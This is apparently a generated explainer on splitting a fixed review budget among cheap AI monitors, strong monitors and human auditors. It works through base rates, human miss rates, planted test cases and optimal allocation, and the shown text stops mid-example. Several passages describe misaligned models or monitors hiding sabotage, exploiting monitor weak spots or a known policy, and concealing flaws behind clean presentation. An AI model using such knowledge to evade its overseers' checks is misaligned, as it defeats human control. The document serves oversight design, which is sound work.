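# How to divide a limited review budget between AI monitors and human auditors

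## What is a review budget, and why can it not all go to the best reviewer?

A review budget is the fixed sum that an organisation can spend in a given period on checking the work of an AI model. Organisations have to decide how to spend it when a model is useful enough to run at scale but its operators do not fully trust it. The model may write code, answer customers or carry out long tasks on the organisation's own computers. It produces far more than any staff could read, so only a few outputs will get a close look, and most will get a quick automated check or none.

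Dividing a review budget is a problem in AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it worked against its operators. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's version, which treats the model as a security team would treat an employee who might be disloyal, with restricted access, logs and monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the most capable systems already have some form of monitoring, though its rigour varies. It adds that monitors are imperfect and open to attack, and lists the use of humans and weaker, relatively trusted models to watch smarter, untrusted ones among the problems that still need research.

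Three kinds of reviewer can check the outputs of an AI model (the reviewed model). A cheap monitor is an AI model that reads every output and scores how suspicious it is, but makes many errors. A strong monitor is a more accurate AI model that is too expensive to run on every output. A human auditor closely examines one output at a time, and each examination is a human audit. Shah and colleagues recommend a hierarchy in which a cheap system looks at everything and passes the most suspicious or unclear cases to more capable, more expensive monitors. This arrangement is called a cascade.

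Monitors are AI models, and Shah and colleagues warn that a monitor might be misaligned and deliberately not report what it finds. Operators therefore have reason to prefer a trusted monitor, meaning a model they are confident does not work against them. Such a model is usually weaker than the one it watches, so part of the monitor's inaccuracy comes from choosing a model that operators can trust.

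### An invented example

Suppose a reviewed model produces 10,000 outputs a day and its operators have $4,100 a day for review. Each output is a complete piece of work, such as a code change or a reply to a customer. The cheap monitor costs $0.01 per output, the strong monitor $1 and a human audit $40. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Both monitors count as trusted models, so they miss problems only because they lack the ability to catch them.

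| Reviewer | Price per output | Cost of checking all 10,000 | Outputs that $4,100 would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor | $0.01 | $100 | all |
| Strong monitor | $1 | $10,000 | 4,100 (41%) |
| Human audit | $40 | $400,000 | 102 (1%) |

Take the human auditor to be the best reviewer of the three. Auditing everything by hand would cost $400,000 a day, nearly a hundred times the budget. Putting the whole $4,100 into human audits buys 102 of them. If the auditors pick outputs by chance and never make a mistake, a bad output still has only about a 1% chance of reaching anyone's desk. The relevant measure here is recall, the share of bad outputs that a reviewer or a whole system catches. When outputs are picked by chance, the recall of the system equals the recall of the reviewer multiplied by the share of outputs that the reviewer sees:

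system recall = reviewer's recall × (outputs checked ÷ all outputs)

A perfect reviewer who sees 1% of the work does worse on this measure than a mediocre one who sees all of it. Spending the whole budget on the strong monitor would cover 41% of the day's outputs and leave no money for a person to investigate its alarms. If those outputs were chosen at random, the monitor's recall could not exceed 41%.

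Running the cheap monitor over everything takes only $100. The remaining $4,000 pays for 100 human audits, or 4,000 checks by the strong monitor, or some mixture in which each audit given up buys forty strong-monitor checks. If *c*, *s* and *h* stand for the number of outputs that go to the cheap monitor, the strong monitor and the human auditors, the budget allows any combination with

0.01*c* + *s* + 40*h* ≤ 4,100.

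A full review policy consists of these three numbers plus a rule for which reviewer gets which outputs, and the rule matters as much as the numbers. Auditing the hundred most suspicious outputs costs the same as auditing a hundred chosen at random regardless of score, but the two catch different problems.

The example ignores timing and counts a catch in full whenever in the day it comes. For some harms, this gives late catches too much credit. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that nobody can recall data once it has been smuggled out, and they give a monitor credit only for an alarm raised between the first harmful step and the completion of the harm.

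Organisations that have no AI to monitor have faced the same problem for years. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) studies how Vanderbilt University Medical Center audits access to patient records, which staff open about 1.8 million times on a workday. Automatic rules produce alerts for under 2% of these accesses, but that is still more than 30,000 alerts, far more than the privacy officers can investigate. The paper's model has the same parts as the example above: a total budget, the amount of it needed to investigate each type of alert, and a choice of which alerts to investigate.

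### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A monitor usually gives each output a suspicion score. Pramod and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 10 and average several scores from the same monitor. An output goes to audit when its score reaches a threshold, which the operators can adjust to suit the number of cases that people have time to review.

Lowering the threshold catches more bad outputs but also flags more harmless ones. The share of harmless outputs that a reviewer flags is the false-positive rate. Dropping the threshold from 8 to 6, for example, might raise recall from 60% to 90% and the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

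Every such curve runs from zero recall and a zero false-positive rate, where the monitor flags nothing, to 100% on both, where it flags everything. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates the second point with a detector that classifies anything with a big red nose as a clown, so it finds every clown but also flags Rudolph the reindeer. Flagging at random gives the straight line between the two points, and a useful monitor's curve bows above that line. A better monitor has a higher curve, while changing the threshold only moves the operators along the same curve.

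The budget decides how far along the curve the operators can go. In the example, $4,000 buys 100 human audits, so if every alarm gets one, the monitor can flag only about 1% of outputs. Only the far left end of the curve is then useful, and a summary of the whole curve can make a monitor look better than it is at that end. Pramod and colleagues similarly report recall with the false-positive rate held below 10%. Even that limit would be too loose for the operators in the example, because a 10% rate means about 1,000 false alarms a day, which would cost $40,000 in human audits. The strong monitor could review the same outputs for $1,000, which is the usual reason for placing one between the first monitor and the human auditors.

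### Why most alarms are false

How likely a flagged output is to be bad depends on the base rate, which is the share of all outputs that are bad, as well as on recall and the false-positive rate. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) discusses the same issue in screening people for security threats, and lists three factors that determine the number of errors: the accuracy of the test, the threshold for a positive result and the base rate.

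Suppose that 1 output in 10,000 is bad, and that a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. On an average day in the example there is one bad output, which the monitor flags nine times out of ten. There are also 9,999 harmless outputs, and it flags 1% of those, or about 100. So the monitor raises roughly 100 false alarms for each true one (111, to be exact). Bayes' theorem gives the general form. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the chance that a flagged output is bad is

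*br* ÷ (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

which here comes to 0.9%. A perfect recall of 100% would raise this figure only to 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%. When bad outputs are this rare, the false-positive rate does nearly all the work.

Axelsson made the point about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. The paper's first example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. The next example is a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson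 believed that a security officer who met so many false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms, even on days when there was time to investigate each one, but the paper does not test this.

The same monitor looks quite different at other base rates:

| Bad outputs in 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
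| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |

Researchers often test monitors under conditions close to those in the bottom row. In one part of Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, 582 of 1,165 transcripts are harmful. They note that misuse is rare in the real world but not in a benchmark designed to study it, so they avoid summary scores that shift with the proportion of harmful cases. A test result such as "99% of alarms were correct" is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the test cases were harmful.

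In practice, the base rate depends on the harm. The AI company Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models for signs that the AI could severely undermine a user's judgment, and found this potential in roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 of them, depending on the subject. The top two rows of the table fall within this range, but the study measured harmful influence on users, so it doesn't provide an estimate for sabotage.

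The cheap monitor is still useful. In the first row, about 1 in 112 flagged outputs is bad, compared with 1 in 10,000 outputs overall, so auditing a flagged output is about 89 times as likely to find a bad one as auditing an output chosen at random. This gain holds only if bad outputs in real use score as high as the ones used to measure the monitor's 90% recall. Whether they do depends on the kind of misbehaviour.

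### Assumptions about the misbehaviour

Shah and colleagues separate mistakes, in which an AI system causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Accidental errors do not react to the review policy. If the cheap monitor is weak on database code, it will miss bad database code at a steady rate, and past records are a fair guide to where the next error will be. A strategic attacker, meaning a system or person that chooses its behaviour based on the review policy, may put all its bad outputs where the monitor is weak.

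The line between the two does not quite match the definition of misalignment. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" very broadly, to include a model that has learned an instinctive bias and one that makes no attempt to hide what it does. For dividing a budget, such a fixed bias resembles an accident, because it does not change when the review policy does.

Deliberate misbehaviour also varies with how much the attacker knows. An attacker who is unaware of the policy may happen to produce the most heavily watched kind of output. Yan and colleagues assume that attackers do know the policy. In their model, the hospital picks a policy, possibly a randomised one, and would-be snoopers observe it before choosing whose record to open. They know the odds of an audit for each type of alert but not which alerts the officers will examine that day. Yan and colleagues therefore reject the intuitive plan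 of always investigating the most serious type of alert first, because a snooper who knows the plan can choose a record by weighing its value against the chance of an audit.

An inspector can also reveal the policy on purpose. Inspection games, a branch of game theory that grew out of arms control in the 1960s, deal with how to use limited inspections against someone who may cheat. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) describes an inspector who becomes a leader through commitment, which means announcing a strategy in advance and binding itself to it.

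Announcing a policy helps most against someone it might deter. In the hospital model, every potential snooper can choose to do nothing, and does so if the expected penalty for being caught outweighs the gain. A hospital employee can lose a job, but it is much less clear what penalty would deter an AI model. A model may be fully aware of the policy and still be undeterrable, in which case more review in one place only moves the attack to another.

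The number of bad acts also matters. Reviewers have one chance to catch a single theft of data, and if they miss it, the harm is done. When the harm comes from a long series of small acts, such as slight flaws spread over hundreds of code changes, they have many chances. Such a series also raises the base rate, though each act may look so mild that it scores no higher than ordinary work.

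## How accurate and how costly are model monitors and human reviewers?

In the invented example, a cheap model check costs a cent, a strong one costs a dollar and a human audit costs $40. The monitor has 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, and the auditors make no mistakes. The prices are plausible for late 2026, though the two model prices will soon be out of date. The accuracy figures are harder to defend, especially the assumption that auditors are never wrong.

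### What a check costs

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a list price of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). At those rates, a dollar pays for a monitor to read 50,000 tokens and write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, which is about right for a careful review of a long coding session. A cent pays for reading only 1,000 tokens. To read all 50,000 for a cent, the cheap monitor would have to cost a fiftieth as much per token and write almost nothing. Operators who trust only a smaller or older model as their strong monitor would pay less than a dollar for a less capable review.

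The $40 audit covers half an hour of a reviewer's time at $80 an hour. That rate changes slowly, while the price of a model check is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

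The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other studies that put the yearly fall between about threefold and a thousandfold, depending on the test and the level of performance.

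Even the slow end of Roodman and Bye's range would change the example within a year. Suppose human audits stay at $40 and the operators keep their $4,100 a day. They drop the cheap monitor, run the strong one on all 10,000 outputs and spend whatever is left on people:

| Yearly fall in model prices | Strong check | Checking all 10,000 | Human audits left over | Strong checks per human audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
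| Today | $1.00 | $10,000 | none (over budget) | 40 |
| 4.7-fold, after one year | $0.21 | $2,128 | 49 | 188 |
| 4.7-fold, after two years | $0.05 | $453 | 91 | 884 |
| 13-fold, after one year | $0.08 | $769 | 83 | 520 |
| 13-fold, after two years | $0.006 | $59 | 101 | 6,760 |

After a year or two, the operators no longer have to ration the strong monitor, but they still have to ration human audits because $4,100 buys at most 102 of them, however cheap the models get. From then on, extra spending on models mainly helps the operators choose better which outputs to audit.

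Falling model prices may not lower the monitoring bill, for two reasons. First, prices fall for a *fixed* level of performance, but a monitor may need to improve along with the model it watches. GPT-6 Astra came out at the same price as the Claude models it competes with, so operators who always want the newest model as their monitor may see no savings. Second, cheaper models also produce more output to review. If the reviewed model's output grows 13-fold while monitoring prices fall 13-fold, the monitoring bill stays the same, and the same hundred audits cover a thirteenth of the share of output they covered before.

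### How often model judges agree with experts

Researchers usually test a model judge by giving it outputs that experts have already labelled and counting the matches. When most outputs are harmless, a judge can match most of the labels and still miss the risky outputs. In a pilot in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a small compressed model matched the author's safety-risk labels on 72% of 54 outputs, compared with the 80% it would have scored by calling every output harmless. It gave the right label to none of the 11 outputs that the author had marked as risky.

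Cohen's kappa is the usual correction. If *p*ₒ is the share of matches and *p*ₑ the share that two judges would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge in the pilot scored 0.14, with an interval that includes zero. The pilot was tiny, and the judge had unusual help because some of the outputs it graded were its own and its instructions included the expected behaviour for each item. It still found none of the risky cases, which are what a cheap monitor is meant to find.

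The mix of cases in larger tests is very different from real use. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems that act in the physical world handle danger, two human experts scored 400 responses and settled their disagreements. They failed 207 responses and passed 193. Of the model judges, GPT-5 came closest to their verdicts. With only 193 good responses, a single false alarm gives a false-positive rate of 0.5%, so the sample is too small to distinguish a monitor with a rate of 0.1% from one with a rate of 0.01%. An operator with 10,000 outputs a day would get about ten false alarms a day at the higher rate and one at the lower.

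Whether the strong monitor is worth its price also depends on the task. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) used the inexpensive GPT-4.1 mini to judge answers to safety prompts, then had three stronger models judge 500 of them again. On average, the stronger models agreed with GPT-4.1 mini 98.1% of the time. For similar tasks, paying a hundred times more for a monitor would change few judgments. But the 98.1% figure measures agreement among models, which can share the same mistakes. The 1.9% disagreement is also large compared with a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Over a day's 10,000 outputs, the models would disagree on 190, of which at most about one could be a real problem.

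The tasks so far have a fairly clear standard, since an answer to a dangerous request is either safe or it isn't, but much of what an organisation would want to check does not. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research to measure how well models predict which of the two an experienced researcher prefers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human experts, and the worst scored about 41%. On 92 pairs, the range expected from coin-flipping is about ten percentage points either side of 50%. Fable 5 was only just above that range, and every other model, including those released after it, was within it.

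Some of the errors in *TASTE* come from the order in which the models see two proposals. Swapping the order moved their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging over both orders helps but doubles the price of the check. Fable 5 improved from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest setting, and was the only model that gained from extra effort in both formats the paper tried. Spending more can therefore make a monitor more accurate, but most of the models in this test did not improve with extra reasoning effort.

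The human figure of 77% requires as much care to interpret, because Baig and colleagues included only the clearest cases, where a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Researchers' first impressions, at all levels of confidence, agreed 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion when only strongly confident judgments were counted, but fewer than a fifth of the comparisons made after discussion met that standard.

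Discussion also raises the paid time per verdict from six minutes to 20. Each researcher had 90 minutes to review 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, and then spent four more minutes on each one talking it over with a colleague, so two people spent ten minutes each. Disagreeing with the experts doesn't prove a model wrong, since the labels are opinions about which research is worth doing. Whether a piece of code contains a hidden flaw is a matter of fact, and both people and models may judge that more reliably than they judge research ideas.

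This evidence doesn't establish a standard recall figure for either the cheap or the strong monitor. The 90% and 1% in the example are achievable on some tasks but unrealistic on others. Operators therefore have to test their monitor on their own outputs, using a sample with enough harmless outputs to estimate the false-positive rate precisely.

### People miss what they rarely see

A human auditor's recall depends on how often bad cases turn up. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background, a rough imitation of a luggage X-ray. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool and 30% when one in a hundred did, even though the tools were no harder to see.

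Fleck and Mitroff (2007) thought the volunteers had got into the habit of pressing "no" too quickly. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, they let people take back their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported a limit to this effect in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* (2009). Hasty key presses seem to explain the misses in simple displays but not in difficult ones such as baggage X-rays, and a code audit surely belongs with the difficult ones.

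Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and missed 12%. This experiment is the most useful for setting a number in the example, because the readers were experts at their normal job and the cases were identical in both conditions.

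If 1 output in 10,000 were bad, an auditor reading 100 random outputs a day would see a bad one about once every 100 days. Very few experiments test rates that low. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) came close, using records from a smartphone game in which players search luggage for forbidden objects. Players found 92% of the objects that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Paid auditors have more reason to care than people playing a phone game, so 27% is probably too low an estimate for them, but the drop in detection for rarer objects fits the other evidence.

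These experiments all used pictures. In *Hacking the Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested a task closer to an auditor's work. People handled 300 simulated office emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks succeeded significantly more often at 1%. They called this a "prevalence paradox" because as automatic filters block more attacks, the remaining ones become rarer and people get worse at spotting them.

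Wolfe and colleagues (2007) argue in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* that people miss more targets when targets are rare because they raise their threshold for saying "yes", which also reduces their false alarms, and not because they become worse at telling a target from clutter. A human auditor who rarely sees a bad output therefore moves towards the lower left of the ROC curve, as a monitor does when its operators raise its threshold, although nobody chose the auditor's new threshold.

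### Tired and trusting reviewers

Human reviewers become less accurate over long shifts. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948), people watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They were already missing more jumps after the first half hour. Later researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement.

An automated aid adds a different kind of error, automation bias, in which people accept what the system tells them despite good evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with no aid. The aid also led some students to act on false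 alerts that the other instruments contradicted.

In a cascade, the auditor always has such an aid. If the strong monitor marks a suspicious passage, the auditor may study that passage and skim the rest. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that reviewers record their own verdict before they see the machine's. This protects their independence, but it takes longer because they must search the whole output without a hint.

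Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and they ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. Users also do less of the underlying work and lose the skill to judge it. The idea goes back to Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare times it fails. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If developers train an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training rewards smooth summaries that discourage a closer look.

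The paper takes a position and reports no new experiment, and some of the evidence it cites is developers' own reports of boredom and distraction. It answers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by noting that a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise. That seems right, but most of the overseers it describes are users who want the agent to finish their own task. A professional auditor with no stake in the output is in a better position, and the paper itself recommends keeping the two roles apart. Auditors could also lose their skills if they have stopped doing the work they check.

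*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on human oversight of AI consists mostly of conceptual arguments and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. The most valuable number for dividing the review budget would be the rate at which professional auditors miss rare sabotage in AI-written code. For now, estimates of that rate have to rely on the X-ray and mammogram studies.

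Human reviewers' accuracy may fall further as models improve. In a December 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Emberson and Das report that US adults recognised images from early versions of the generator Midjourney as AI-made about 71% of the time, but did so only 54% of the time, close to chance, for models released since 2025. These were ordinary adults, and spotting a fake picture is a different skill from auditing code, but the drop shows how quickly the cues people rely on can disappear.

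### When the queue outgrows the reviewers

Software teams already have more AI output than they can read. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey by the publisher LeadDev of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has a commercial interest in that answer.

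In the same survey, 82% said that developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand before it is added to the codebase. Yet 58% said they understand the intent of that code but not every detail, and 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. A team that reviews all its code this way has nominal coverage of 100%, but its recall, the share of defects it catches, is unknown. Most could not calculate it, since only 22% said their organisations track the defects that reach users. And 68% said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need a closer look, which a monitor's score is meant to indicate.

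Apache DataFusion, an open-source database engine, has a public review queue, so its backlog can be checked directly. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, reports that the project had about 300 open pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting review) in the summer and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Writing a change used to take more effort than reviewing it, which kept the queue short without anyone managing it. With AI agents, reviewing a change now takes more effort than writing it.

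In response, the maintainers now limit outside contributors to three open pull requests at a time and quickly close any that nobody appears to take responsibility for. Lamb also sends more changes back for rework. One arrived with over 1,200 changed lines and was merged after several rounds with 191, which clearly showed what the change did. Operators could likewise require a reviewed model to deliver its work in small, easily read pieces, so that each audit takes less time and the $40 pays for more audits. A strategic attacker might use a clean presentation to hide something, so this saves more on accidental errors than on deliberate ones.

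Lamb also notices maintainers who seem to approve changes solely because a coding agent has approved them. Each of those approvals would appear in the records as a human review. An operator under pressure can get more audits from the same payroll by letting each one become shallower, which will make the review budget look better.

### Getting more from each audit

If people miss a larger share of bad cases when those cases are rare, operators can raise reviewers' recall by increasing the proportion of bad cases in what they read. A monitor does this automatically when it passes on the outputs it scores as most suspicious. The email filters that worried Sawyer and Hancock have the opposite effect, because they block the bad emails they catch and so lower the proportion that people see.

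With the cheap monitor alone, bad outputs are still too rare among those the auditors review. In the example, the monitor flags about 101 outputs a day, of which 0.9 are bad on average, or about 1 in 100. If Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's figures applied here, the auditors would miss 30% of the bad outputs they reviewed, and the recall of the whole system would be 0.9 × 0.70, or 63%, instead of the 90% it would be with perfect auditors.

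Now put the strong monitor in between. Assume that, of the outputs the cheap monitor flagged, it passes on 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the harmless ones. About six outputs a day then reach a person, and about 14% of them are bad. At one target in ten the volunteers missed 16%. Using that figure,

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.84 = 68%.

The system catches more bad outputs with the additional filter, even though the filter discards a tenth of those it sees. The strong monitor could discard up to 17% of them before the system's catch rate fell below 63%, because 0.70 ÷ 0.84 is 0.83. It is also far cheaper to spend $101 on the strong monitor and about $240 on audits than to audit every flagged output for about $4,000. The five-point gain is only an illustration, because the 5% is an assumption and the miss rates come from pictures of tools. The saving is more certain, since it depends only on how many harmless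 outputs the strong monitor clears.

Another way to make bad outputs less rare is to plant known ones in the auditors' queue without telling them which ones they are. Airport X-ray machines already insert images of fictional weapons into scans of real bags, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors, which they call canaries, to detect when a reviewer's judgment is slipping. A reviewer who misses a canary can then be given a break, a different task or retraining.

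Every planted case takes the place of a real one, so more is not always better. Suppose the operators have only the cheap monitor and 100 audits, and they drop real cases at random to make room:

| Planted share of audits | Auditors' recall (from Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner) | Real cases still audited | Flagged bad outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| 10% | 84% | 90% | 76% |
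| 50% | 93% | 50% | 47% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. On these figures, giving up a tenth of the audits is reasonable, but giving up half is far too much. Operators will lose less than the table shows if they drop the least suspicious real cases rather than random ones.

A short burst of frequent targets may work better than a steady trickle of them. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that brief retraining with frequent targets and full feedback let people keep a good threshold for saying "yes" afterwards, when targets were rare again and they got no feedback. Other attempts in the paper to shift the threshold failed. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) repeated the idea with 125 newly trained airport officers in *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners*. The officers detected more threats in a rare-threat session after such a burst than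 in earlier rare-threat sessions. Because the burst shifts the threshold, the officers also became readier to say "yes" in general, and auditors retrained this way will raise more false alarms for someone to resolve.

Planted cases also measure the auditors' recall, which was missing. If auditors catch 8 of 10 planted cases, the 95% confidence interval for their recall runs from about 44% to 97%, which is too wide to be much use. If they catch 80 of 100, it narrows to about 71% to 87%. At $40 an audit, 100 cases cost $4,000, or roughly one day's budget. Planting ten a day for ten working days would serve both purposes.

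The measured recall applies only to the kinds of problems that someone thought to plant. In the smartphone game, detection depended on how rare each particular object was, and players missed the ultra-rare ones even though they kept finding others. Auditors who see the same planted backdoor every week will become very good at finding that backdoor, so the planted cases need to vary and to look like work the reviewed model would produce.

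## How should the budget be split when the errors are not deliberate?

Accidental errors do not change in response to the review policy, so operators can learn from past records which outputs are likely to be bad and spend the budget where it finds the most errors. This problem has an exact solution that combines a 1933 theorem about ranking with a way to account for prices.

### Which outputs to check first

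Call everything the operators know about an output *x*. It may be a suspicion score alone, or a score together with the type of task. Let *f*₁(*x*) be the share of bad outputs that look like *x*, and *f*₀(*x*) the share of harmless outputs that do. Statisticians call the ratio of the two the likelihood ratio:

*L*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*) ÷ *f*₀(*x*).

If 10% of bad outputs score a 9 and only 0.2% of harmless ones do, a score of 9 has a likelihood ratio of 50.

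The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the flagging rule with the highest possible recall for a given limit on the false-positive rate. The rule flags every output with a likelihood ratio above a cut-off *k* and none with a ratio below it. Operators set *k* so that the false-positive rate equals the limit. If several outputs fall exactly at the cut-off, operators can choose at random which of those to flag.

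No rule with the same false-positive rate has higher recall than the cut-off rule, because any departure from it swaps outputs with higher ratios for outputs with lower ones. Suppose a rule skips some outputs with a ratio of 50 and flags some with a ratio of 5 instead. To keep the same false-positive rate, it has to swap equal shares of the harmless outputs, say 0.1% each way. It then misses 50 × 0.1% = 5% of all bad outputs that the cut-off rule would catch, and gains only 5 × 0.1% = 0.5%.

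Operators who can afford 100 audits have a limit on the number of flagged outputs, not on the false-positive rate, but the ranking is the same. Bayes' theorem gives

odds that an output is bad = [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] × *L*(*x*),

where *b* is the base rate. Since *b* is the same for the whole day's work, the outputs with the highest likelihood ratios are also the most likely to be bad, and 100 equally good audits find the most if they go to the top 100.

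Ranking outputs by a monitor's raw score can waste audits, because the raw score is not a likelihood ratio. If the monitor is weak on database code, bad database code often gets a middling score. A 5 on database code may then be a worse sign than a 7 on a customer reply, and should be audited first. Operators can correct for this by counting, for each type of task, how often outputs with a given score turned out to be bad.

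### What each dollar buys

The lemma covers one kind of check at one price. With several kinds, operators also have to decide which check each output gets. Let *d*ᵢⱼ be the chance that output *i* is bad times the chance that check *j* catches it if it is, and let *c*ⱼ be the price of check *j*. The aim is to choose the checks that maximize the total *d*ᵢⱼ within the budget.

The usual tool is a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which acts as an exchange rate between dollars and detections. For each output separately, the operators choose the option with the largest

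*d*ᵢⱼ − λ*c*ⱼ,

where leaving the output alone counts as zero. At a high λ almost no check is worth its price. They lower λ until the chosen checks use up the budget. No other plan with the same total cost can then have a higher expected number of detections, because every output already has the option that scores best at that exchange rate.

In practice, this means buying the check that adds the most expected detection per dollar, then the next best, and so on until the money runs out. A second check of the same output should be valued only for the errors it would catch that the first would have missed. Even a strong check catches nothing by itself if it only decides what a human will read, so operators should price it together with the audits it leads to.

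The multiplier λ also gives the number of extra detections that one more dollar of budget would buy. Operators can use yesterday's λ to judge each output as it arrives, without waiting to rank the whole day's work, and adjust it when spending runs too high or too low. Where some errors do more harm than others, they can weight *d* by the harm, so that an error ten times as bad counts ten times as much.

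### Solving the example

In the invented example, one output in 10,000 is bad, and the operators have $4,000 a day left after the cheap monitor has read everything. Suppose the cheap monitor is weaker than the one with 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The top 1% of outputs in its ranking contain 50% of the bad ones, the top 5% contain 70%, the top 10% contain 80% and the top 20% contain 88%. Human auditors recognise 95% of the bad outputs they read, and an alarm counts as a catch only when a person confirms it.

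The two monitors also make independent errors, so the strong monitor is as likely to catch a bad output that the cheap one missed as any other bad output. This assumption is optimistic, since two language models may well miss the same things.

If the remaining $4,000 all goes to human audits, people read the top 100 outputs and catch 0.50 × 0.95 = 47.5% of the bad ones. Alternatively, the strong monitor can read a longer list and choose which outputs on it deserve an audit:

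| Strong checks | Human audits | Bad outputs on the strong monitor's list | Share of those it passes to a human | Bad outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | – | 47.5% |
| 500 | 87 | 70% | 94% | 62.5% |
| 1,000 | 75 | 80% | 90% | 68.4% |
| 2,000 | 50 | 88% | 80% | 66.9% |

The last column is the product of the two before it and the auditors' 95%. Running 4,000 strong checks would leave no money for audits, so nobody would confirm anything.

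The best split lies in the middle because each extra strong check lengthens the list, which brings in more of the bad outputs, but also takes money from the audits, which forces the strong monitor to be choosier. With 500 checks and 87 audits, the strong monitor can send 17.4% of what it reads to the auditors, but with 2,000 checks and 50 audits, it can send only 2.5%. Going from 500 checks to 1,000 raises the share of bad outputs that reach the list by a seventh and lowers the strong monitor's recall by less than a twentieth. Doubling again to 2,000 raises that share by only a tenth and lowers recall by a ninth, so the system catches slightly fewer bad outputs.

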